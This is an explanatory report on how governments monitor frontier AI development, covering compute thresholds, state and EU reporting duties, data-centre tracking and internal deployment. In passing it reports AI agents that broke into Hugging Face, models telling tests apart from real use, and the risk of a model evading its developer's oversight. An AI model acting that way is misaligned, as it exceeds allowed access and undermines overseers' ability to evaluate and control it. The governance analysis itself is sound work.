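# How national governments can monitor frontier AI development and coordinate with sub-national and international bodies

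## Why governments monitor frontier AI, and what monitoring consists of

Governments monitor frontier AI by regularly collecting information about the most capable AI systems for officials to use in their decisions. Officials want to know what these systems can do, which companies are building them, how the companies handle the risks, and what has already gone wrong. Some of this information is public, and a handful of companies hold most of the rest. Designing a monitoring programme largely means deciding how much of the unpublished information to ask for, on what authority, and what to do with it.

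*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. To train a model, the developer runs a huge dataset through it while an algorithm adjusts its billions or even trillions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, and researchers often cannot trace why a given input leads to a given output. Developers therefore learn what a model can do largely by testing it, as an outsider would.

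Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need over 3,000 years to do that many. Developers therefore split the work of training a frontier model among 10,000 to 100,000 chips (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing such a model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Few organisations can spend that much, so training compute gives governments a rough idea of whom to watch. It is only a rough guide because developers can also make a model more capable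 by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which training compute doesn't include.

Model evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks. Others test for a particular danger, such as whether the model can help carry out a cyberattack or design a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that benchmark scores predict real-world behaviour poorly, that no tester can foresee every use, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Even a government with all of a company's scores would therefore remain uncertain about some of a model's abilities and behaviour.

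### What companies know and governments do not

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose and how the model did in internal tests. Outsiders mostly do not, which Bengio and colleagues call an information asymmetry. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold this information, including intellectual property and security, but withholding it can also hide the use of unlicensed data. Training costs too much for independent researchers to check the work by repeating it.

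The gap is widest for internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company, often before any public release. Internal use leaves almost none of the traces that a public product does, such as customers, complaints and outside tests. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which a regulator needs to know a system's training compute, capabilities and uses to establish that it has jurisdiction, but cannot compel the company to disclose these facts until it has done so.

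Activity inside AI companies matters more as they use AI to do AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's own figures, that AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It is uncertain whether such automation will sharply accelerate progress, and the paper points out that much of the data needed to settle the question exists only within the companies. The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were also running internally, at OpenAI.

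All this is harder because the best systems improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years. Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments can ease this dilemma by first writing laws that produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interprets California's law in this way. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims.

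### The 2021 proposal

The case for systematic monitoring predates these laws. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, then at the University of Cambridge and Anthropic respectively, made it in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). The paper argued that technical progress kept surprising governments, even though technologies such as computer vision and synthetic media had been developed publicly for well over a decade. It described the usual response, convening a group of experts, as too slow and too ad hoc. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but they had no comparable measurements for AI.

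The proposal defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as measurement kept up over time so that officials can see change and act on it. Two evaluations of facial recognition were measurement but not monitoring, because each covered a single point in time. In 2018 an academic project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated more than a hundred systems and also found significant disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to produce such results continuously, because developers keep updating their systems and a product that complies today may not comply after the next update. With continuous results from several areas, analysts could also compare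 trends. If AI for attacking computer systems were advancing much faster than AI for defending them, a government might want to shift its funding.

They proposed that governments track systems already in use by testing them for bias, robustness and potential for misuse, and fund new measures where none existed. They also proposed tracking progress towards future systems, using counts of research papers by topic, scores on common benchmarks, and the computing power, data, talent and money going into AI development. These inputs could sometimes give earlier warning than benchmark scores. For language models, research had already linked the compute used in development to a system's potential impact, so a government that knew where large computations were running would have some idea of who was about to deploy a powerful system.

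Whittlestone and Clark listed six uses for the data:

- checking whether deployed systems conform to regulation;
- publishing rankings, on fairness for instance, so that companies compete to do well;
- setting common methods for impact assessment, before industry ends up marking its own work;
- comparing a country's AI sector with those of other countries;
- directing research funding to neglected or stuck areas;
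- early warning of risks and opportunities.

They recommended that governments set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure (pooled datasets, search tools, indexes), while academics and private contractors take on the parts that need deeper expertise. Doing work in-house would keep it closer to what policymakers needed and train civil servants to understand the technology. They suggested starting with small pilots, such as a national record of harms caused by AI, a count of AI adoption by sector, competitions to find vulnerabilities in widely used vision systems, or a tally of who controls the talent, chips and data.

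They feared that a government might invest in a "measurement body" that had no connection to the right parts of government and produced nothing needed for a specific decision. To avoid this, they proposed starting each pilot from a clear policy need, with named officials waiting for the answer.

If governments did not take up the proposal, Whittlestone and Clark predicted some version of the following over the coming years:

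1. Companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy AI that imposes costs on others, and governments would have no tools to respond.
2. The information gap between government and industry would widen, deployments would catch policymakers unawares, and hurried, uninformed lawmaking would follow.
3. Other interests would fill the gap, most likely through privately funded measurement schemes that served narrow commercial ends.

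### From public data to inside information

A footnote in the 2021 proposal limits governments to analysing what is commercially available, with no more access than an ordinary customer could expect. The proposal does not advocate privileged access to companies' intellectual property. It makes an exception for security, where governments would draw on classified data and perhaps exchange confidential information with industry about emerging threats. This position was sensible at the time because researchers posted their papers openly, and a reader could often work out from a paper how much compute a result had taken.

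In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and declined to disclose its size, hardware, training compute or dataset, citing competition and safety. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a June 2023 post by Mulani and Whittlestone for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, described policymaking after the launch of ChatGPT as hasty and panicked. Whittlestone and Clark had predicted something close to this two years earlier. Mulani and Whittlestone also warned that public information was becoming scarcer, and that the delay between developing a capability and announcing it might grow because companies were testing more before release. A government that waited for the product would therefore learn of the capability late.

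One proposal was a "training run report" that leading developers would voluntarily send to the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. It would apply only to new models above some level of compute or generality. Developers would describe the evaluations they had run and the results, including tests for cyber-offence, weapon design and self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself). They would also report the compute used, the training time, and the number, type and location of the chips. They would send a first version before training began and fuller versions during training and before and after release, ideally giving at least a month's notice of both training and deployment.

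Three companies had just pledged to give the UK government early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone thought the government would still need reports from them. The reports would cover tests that officials lacked the expertise to run, facts that nobody could learn by using a model, and plans for models that did not yet exist. The two envisaged a team of one policy manager and two subject experts, who would pass recommendations to standards bodies, regulators and security advisers. They saw two main dangers. Secrets might leak to competitors or criminals, so the government would need to limit tightly who could read the reports. Companies might also avoid running tests that could reveal risks, so the government might have to give assurances about how it would use the results, possibly including protection from liability. The second problem looks harder, since a company that disliked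 the terms of a voluntary scheme could stay out.

A month later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) argued for compulsion where voluntary cooperation fell short. The institute, a British research body, adopted the 2021 definitions and surveyed who was already tracking AI. It found annual reports from Stanford University and from two venture capitalists, a database of models by the non-profit Epoch, a public database of incidents, a forecasting platform and a European Commission project. This group was more mixed than Whittlestone and Clark had expected when they predicted commercial capture. The trackers' main weakness was their reliance on public information. Epoch had to estimate compute where developers gave no figure, and it would miss unreleased models.

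The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that a government can do what these trackers cannot, because companies may trust it with commercial secrets and it can resort to the law. A government could mandate standard reports on training compute and data, require cloud providers to collect documentation from customers who train models, and impose disclosure duties on developers whose systems pass a risk threshold. An elected government also arguably has a more legitimate claim than a company to decide which information is too hazardous to spread and which a regulator needs. The institute also discussed inspections, audits, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and warned that companies might under-report for fear of penalties. It suggested piloting a national repository of AI harms, regular figures on compute use, and a request that developers give notice of large training runs.

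Proposals have kept moving in this direction. A 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, including Clark, asks policymakers to consider requiring companies to give governments and outside auditors standardised reports on how far they have automated their own research. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed a disclosure framework on the same subject in October 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The risk of misuse may also strengthen the case for required reporting. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers may publish less about some aspects of their systems so that attackers cannot use the details to break safeguards. A government that relied on public data would then have less information as the risks grew.

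### Monitoring, licensing and restriction

Monitoring gives a government information, but it does not by itself give anyone the power to stop a model. Licensing requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model, and restriction outlaws certain training or uses altogether. The current US federal scheme is a form of monitoring, at least on paper. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which developers may give agencies access to certain models for up to 30 days before broader release. Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026) notes that the order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks (developers' written plans for assessing and reducing severe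 risks).

Restricting AI development requires far more monitoring. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a regime in which states prohibit training above a compute threshold, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and verify one another's compliance. The ban targets training because a model that needs tens of thousands of chips to train can afterwards run on a few, and it is hard to prove that every copy has been deleted. Such a regime requires intrusive monitoring, since inspectors must know where the chips are and what they are computing. Governments can also monitor AI without restricting it, though Barnett allows that a government content with company reports and legal liability may have little use for comprehensive surveillance of training runs.

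In practice, the distinction between voluntary and mandatory participation can be unclear. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary critical of the federal scheme, De Mooy (2026) notes that in the weeks after the order, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. De Mooy concedes that security review before release is reasonable in principle, but objects that a review without published thresholds or deadlines depends on officials' discretion. A company that fears an export-control order may not regard its participation as voluntary, even if the text describes it that way.

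### The steps of a monitoring programme

Whatever its legal basis, a programme has to get through six steps.

1. Decide which developers and models it covers. Most laws use a compute threshold, and thresholds age: Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.
2. Collect reports, both regular ones on models and safeguards and prompt ones when something goes wrong.
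3. Test models directly, as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute does, because a developer's own evaluations may be incomplete or mistaken.
4. Verify that reports are true and that companies do what their safety frameworks promise. This usually takes non-public information, which auditors, inspectors or employees can supply.
5. Pass the results to someone who can act on them, be it a regulator, a minister or a security agency. Whittlestone and Clark's isolated measurement body would fail here, however good its data.
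6. Share findings with other governments. Companies often build a system in one country and deploy it in many, and a government with no frontier developer on its territory has little power to demand reports of its own.

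## Which developers and models are covered

A government has to decide which developers to monitor before it knows how capable their models are, because people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, as Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The main frontier laws therefore select models by a threshold of training compute, which developers plan in advance and a law can state as a number, although capability would be a more direct measure of danger. The American laws also use a revenue test to select companies.

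### Counting training compute

A simple formula gives a reasonable estimate for most language models:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given input, and N counts only those in use. Tokens are the word fragments into which the developer splits the training text. The 6 is approximately the number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

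Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 1.8×10^25 FLOP

That is close to the 2×10^25 that Belfield gives for GPT-4, above the European Union's threshold of 10^25, and less than a fifth of the 10^26 threshold used by the American states.

Developers now do a good deal of training after this stage. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as a maths problem or a piece of code, and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that score well. Suppose the developer uses another 9×10^25 FLOP for this. The total is then 1.08×10^26 FLOP, so the state laws cover the model only if reinforcement learning counts.

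It does count in California, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and New York's law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, includes it by name. Illinois counts any material modification of an earlier model, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

Even so, a developer near the threshold may have some discretion over whether to count itself as above it. Reinforcement learning uses compute both to generate attempts and to learn from them. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and learning from it about 6N, so if the developer learns from every attempt once, generation accounts for a quarter of the 9×10^25. Leaving out that quarter would reduce the total to 8.55×10^25, below the threshold. New York's definition is most naturally read as including both generation and learning, but it gives no method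 of counting.

### The 2023 executive order and its revocation

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the order contained two complementary definitions of covered models. One described dangerous capabilities. The other set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until the Commerce Department could write a better one. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that no model on the market had yet crossed 10^26.

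Belfield sorts the resulting duties into four groups. Companies had to notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their physical and cyber security, report large data centres and large cloud jobs for foreign customers, and share the results of safety tests. The order set the threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

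In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this reporting quarterly. Companies would have disclosed any plans to train a model above the threshold or acquire a large cluster within the next six months, and then answered questions about security and testing. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended mandatory federal reporting on large training runs before the government had built the continuous record that Whittlestone and Clark had called for.

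While the order was in force, Belfield worked out how each group of duties might grow as models became more dangerous.

1. **Training runs.** Notice of a planned run could become a risk assessment, in which the developer makes a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, as the operators of nuclear plants do. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run.
2. **Security.** Descriptions of a company's defences could become fixed standards. RAND, a research institute, has defined five security levels, and Belfield reports that no company then met the third, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders.
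3. **Data centres.** Notice of large facilities could become continuing, anonymised reports on how much the chips are in use, which auditors and later inspectors would check.
4. **Release.** Sharing test results could become a "release gate", where a regulator authorises deployment on the strength of independent tests.

Governments could make access to advanced chips conditional on taking part in the scheme, which would give them leverage over any company that needs tens of thousands of chips. Belfield expects the burden to fall on few companies, since only five to ten are competing and each can manage perhaps one or two frontier training runs a year. He says the scheme assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of compute. Big algorithmic improvements, or ways of spreading training across many small sites, would weaken the case for it. The later stages of the scheme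 amount to licensing, but a government could adopt the earlier stages alone.

### The thresholds now in law

The 10^26 threshold remained in use after the order ended. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois figure matches it. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would also use it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says California, New York and Illinois share one regulatory template.

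New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to use California's wording. Under the version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, a model was covered only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

A law that required both the compute and cost tests to be met would have stopped covering 10^26 training runs as they got cheaper, even though the models were no less capable. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security that the price of such a run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029.

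| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Notice or registration | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for the strictest duties, 10^23 for basic ones | None | Developer notifies the European Commission within two weeks | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for "large" developers | No registration | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for "large" developers | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | 1 January 2027 |
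| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for "large" developers | Disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |

The revenue test determines how much a company has to do. Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies that pass both tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York's law likewise requires every frontier developer to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but only large ones must publish a safety framework. This spares small companies, but a start-up that raises billions of dollars and trains a frontier model before selling anything would also escape most of the duties.

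Outsiders can only estimate how many models these laws cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), used Epoch's database of models, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the European threshold covers about eighteen models, while the state laws cover only two companies, xAI and OpenAI. Yet The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York. A government that relied on a list compiled from public information could easily leave out a leading developer, which is a good reason to require companies to identify themselves.

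### Notification and registration

The European duty applies to each model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their compute, the notice should often arrive before training ends. In the worked example, the developer would know from its first-stage plan that the model would reach 1.8×10^25 FLOP. A model that passes the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, the Act's term for risk serious enough to justify the strictest duties. According to Maldonado's summary, the developer can try to rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

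New York registers companies. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), the state opened its portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to use it. From then on, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* records. The statement gives:

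- the company's legal identity and every name it trades under;
- its main address and its offices in New York;
- its owners, down to a 5 per cent stake for a private company but only 50 per cent for a listed one;
- three named contacts for official questions.

Registered companies share the cost of the state office that administers the law, and the office publishes a list of them. The statute gives the office no power to refuse a statement because it thinks a model is dangerous, although the wording resembles that of a licence.

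None of the listed items covers compute, chips or planned training runs. The office may request further information, including some of this, but the statute does not require it to. Companies also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue and their connections to the state. Until officials look at these memoranda, they may not notice a company that has counted its reinforcement learning compute in its own favour.

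The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company concerned. If a large developer fails to submit a required document, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

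According to Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, the duties that begin in Illinois on 1 January 2027 include a similar filing, a disclosure statement to the state's emergency management agency.

New York's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun training and intends to use more compute than the threshold. The company in the worked example would therefore qualify on the first day of training if it already planned the reinforcement learning. But the law does not require it to report the run to the state, so it could become a frontier developer months before any official heard of the model.

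### Watching data centres and cloud computing

Governments can also look for computing capacity, which is large, expensive and hard to hide. This method does not depend on developers being honest about their models, but officials learn less about the models from it.

Cloud companies know who rents their chips, how many and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the rental time gives an upper limit on the compute a customer could have used for training. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that trained large models with potentially dangerous uses. California's SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed know-your-customer duties on the operators of computing clusters. The laws that California and New York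 later passed place duties only on developers, as CSIS notes. Cloud reporting would miss companies that own their data centres, and a customer could split a job among several providers.

A register of data centres would fill part of that gap. The European Union already requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report each year on their energy use. Regulators designed this requirement for energy policy, so it doesn't record which AI developer is using a site. A register for monitoring AI would also need to list the number and type of chips and the names of the main tenants.

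Local authorities often learn of a new data centre first. Builders need planning permission, a connection to the electricity grid and, in many places, an air-quality permit for back-up generators. The applications can show the planned power supply months or years before the chips arrive, but they are held by county and city offices and were not intended for a national AI agency. Satellite images can then show whether construction is on schedule and how much cooling equipment the owner has installed.

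Power gives a rough measure of computing capacity. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. The site can run about 70,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and training keeps it busy 40 per cent of the time, the site could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 41 days. An analyst could work this out without the owner's help, but could not tell from a photograph of the roof whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

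Belfield describes a proposal for checking what chips are doing, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip fails to answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, grade such methods by how ready the technology is. They find no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers or to periodic inspections of data centres. They judge that concentrating chips in a few registered sites would take significant effort, and they rate the readiness of chips that verify their own location as low, the grade for methods without a working prototype. The grades, which are preliminary estimates and don't measure political difficulty, suggest that a government could know where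 most large clusters are well before it could verify remotely what each one was computing.

### What a compute threshold misses

Training compute is a proxy for capability, and it becomes a worse one as developers learn to do more with less compute. Barnett's *The Closing Window* cites yearly efficiency gains ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold, and the two ends of that range support quite different policies. If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, a developer could reproduce it with less than 10^25 FLOP after about two years and one month at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast rate. A legislature that reviews its threshold every year or two might keep up with the slow rate, but at the fast rate the capability would fall below even the lower European threshold before most legislatures had held a hearing.

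Maldonado also worries about the opposite error, that a threshold meant for a handful of systems would cover many that pose no exceptional danger. She reports Epoch's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The revenue test reduces this problem in the American states, because most duties fall on companies and a few companies may account for many of the models. The EU has no revenue test, so it has to rely on rebuttal or on raising the threshold.

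These two errors call for opposite corrections, and which matters more depends on what the threshold is for. Belfield intends the threshold to rise over time so that it keeps covering only a few frontier systems. That works if the main danger comes from the newest and least understood models. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon remains dangerous when better models exist, and the threshold for that danger should fall as training gets more efficient. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as those the bill covered.

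*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that rules tied to the scale of pretraining, the first large stage of training, become less effective as companies turn to models that reason at length before they answer. The laws partly address this, since they count the compute developers use for the reinforcement learning that teaches such reasoning. But they don't count compute used at inference, when a model is answering, so extra computing time per question brings a model no closer to the threshold.

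One remedy, proposed in a Carnegie Endowment publication (2025), is to decide which developers to regulate by features of the whole company, such as its total yearly spending on AI research or compute. This would cover a company that spends heavily on inference or on many small models, as well as a rich start-up with no revenue. It would miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply, and officials would need access to companies' private accounts to apply it.

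Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The first version of New York's law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. CSIS links that clause to DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reportedly cost only $6 million. It defends removing the clause because other techniques could produce small, powerful models that the clause would miss. The objection is fair, but the final law doesn't cover either kind of small model unless its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

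Open-weight models have published parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them. New York's definition depends on the compute that a developer has itself used or intends to use, so a company that makes modest changes to someone else's published model seems to fall outside it. The original developer may be abroad, where American revenue tests and penalties are hard to apply. New York's law does cover foreign companies whose models operate in the state, but it is harder to enforce against a company with no staff or assets there, and a foreign developer may decide it can ignore the registration portal.

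### Revising thresholds and designating models

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept that the thresholds are crude and treat them as a first filter. Officials can use a threshold to decide which developers to question, then use test results to decide which models deserve close attention. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested at the time of the veto, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It recommends that governments be able to change a threshold's metric as well as its value.

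The EU has gone furthest in this direction. Maldonado notes that the Commission can amend the thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to reflect better algorithms and hardware. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the Commission and its AI Office can also designate individual models below 10^25 FLOP based on their capabilities. A cheap distilled model from abroad could therefore come under the strictest duties without a new law.

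California considered a more flexible way to set the compute threshold than the one it adopted. Under SB 1047, a new state division would have set the threshold from 2027, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes only guidance from the Department of Technology, which the legislature can use to redefine who is covered. New York's office may recommend updates in the annual reports it must produce from 2028. In both states, legislators must pass an amendment to change the threshold. This protects companies from an agency that keeps extending its own reach, but if the faster estimates of efficiency gains are right, the law would fall well behind.

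Maldonado proposes that Congress direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis rate capability thresholds as less ready than compute thresholds, and the weaknesses of model evaluation give some reason to agree. Officials also cannot test a model they don't know about. So compute seems better for deciding which developers to question, and capability for deciding which models need the strictest duties.

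Designation works best where officials can get access to the model. They can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's cooperation, so some of the models that fall below a compute threshold are among the easiest to examine. A model trained below the threshold and used only internally by its developer is harder to cover, because officials receive no notification and have no product to test.

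## What developers must report regularly

California, New York and Illinois require developers covered by their frontier AI laws to file nearly the same regular reports, which are separate from the reports companies make when something goes wrong. The duties below come from the three statutes: SB 53, as recorded in the AI law database AGORA under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

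| Report | Who files it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Reviewed at least once a year |
| Notice of a change to the framework | Large developers | The public | Within 30 days of a material change |
| Release report | All frontier developers, with more from large ones | The public | On or before release of a new or substantially modified model |
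| Summary of risk from internal deployment | Large developers | A state office, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way. The Code's chapter on the riskiest models, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, calls for similar documents, but developers send them to the EU AI Office.

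### Safety frameworks

A framework describes how a company handles catastrophic risk. The three states require frameworks to cover the same ten topics. The company must explain how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews them before releasing the model or using it extensively internally. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and responds to incidents, and must address the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

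The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A model that carried out thousands of separate frauds could cause a billion dollars of losses without meeting this definition, so a framework need not mention that danger.

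Each company writes its own rules on these topics and must then follow them. In California and New York, a company that breaks its own framework violates the law, even if no harm results. This makes a formerly voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep the promise vague. New York's drafters seem to have seen this problem. California requires a framework that describes how the company "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. Illinois uses California's wording and does not require a framework until 2028.

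The European chapter is more specific. A developer that signs the Code sorts each serious risk into tiers, states which tiers it considers acceptable, and describes the safeguards it would need on reaching each one. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and explains its assumptions. No state law requires such a forecast. It may be the most useful item in the framework for a government, since it gives warning of a capability before it exists.

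The developer must formally adopt the European framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has passed the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. Since the notice is due within two weeks of passing the threshold, the framework should be in place at most six weeks after the model passes it.

In the three states, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The rule doesn't require advance notice, so a company could apparently loosen a safeguard, release a model under the new terms and explain the change a few weeks later. Signatories to the European Code keep a changelog that records how and why they altered each version. New York and Illinois also require a company to renew its registration when its ownership or other registered details change.

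### Reports at release

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A small developer need only list its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took under their framework. A company can put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers already tend to publish with a model. Illinois also wants the large developers' summaries in machine-readable form, so that others can check claims more easily.

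These reports give a government little time to act. They are due on or before the day of release, so officials may see them no earlier than customers do. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted a month's notice. The European chapter requires the developer to complete a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and to report its measures to the AI Office.

Companies also have some say in when a report is due. Developers update their models often, and each framework sets out how the company decides whether an update is substantial enough to need a new report. So two companies could make the same change to similar models, and only one would have to report it.

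From January 2027, Illinois requires developers' release reports to summarise assessments made under their frameworks, but it does not require the frameworks themselves until a year later. This gap should matter little in practice because California has required a framework since January 2026.

### Internal deployment

Outsiders have the most trouble seeing what a developer's models do before release. The state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation. A company can therefore use a model across its own research teams and let outside testers examine it without having to publish a report.

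Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 February, starts using it for internal research that day, and begins selling access on 1 October. The release report is due eight months after the internal use began. By then, the model may have written much of the code for its successor. If the developer never sells access, no release report is due.

The three-monthly summary is meant to fill this gap. A large developer in California must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. In the example, the office would receive two or three of these summaries before the release report appeared. But the company can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. In New York and Illinois, the state office must agree to the change.

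SB 53 doesn't list what a summary must contain. Because it requires a summary of "any" assessment, a company that made none in a given quarter may be able to send nothing. The company must still follow its own framework, which has to cover internal risks. But if the framework commits the company to only one assessment a year, the office may receive little in the other three quarters.

Only officials who need to know may read the summaries, and public records laws do not apply to them. New York's office can share them with other government bodies. The sharing clauses in California and Illinois cover reports of serious incidents but don't mention these summaries, so a federal agency investigating a company may find it easier to get its summaries from New York than from California.

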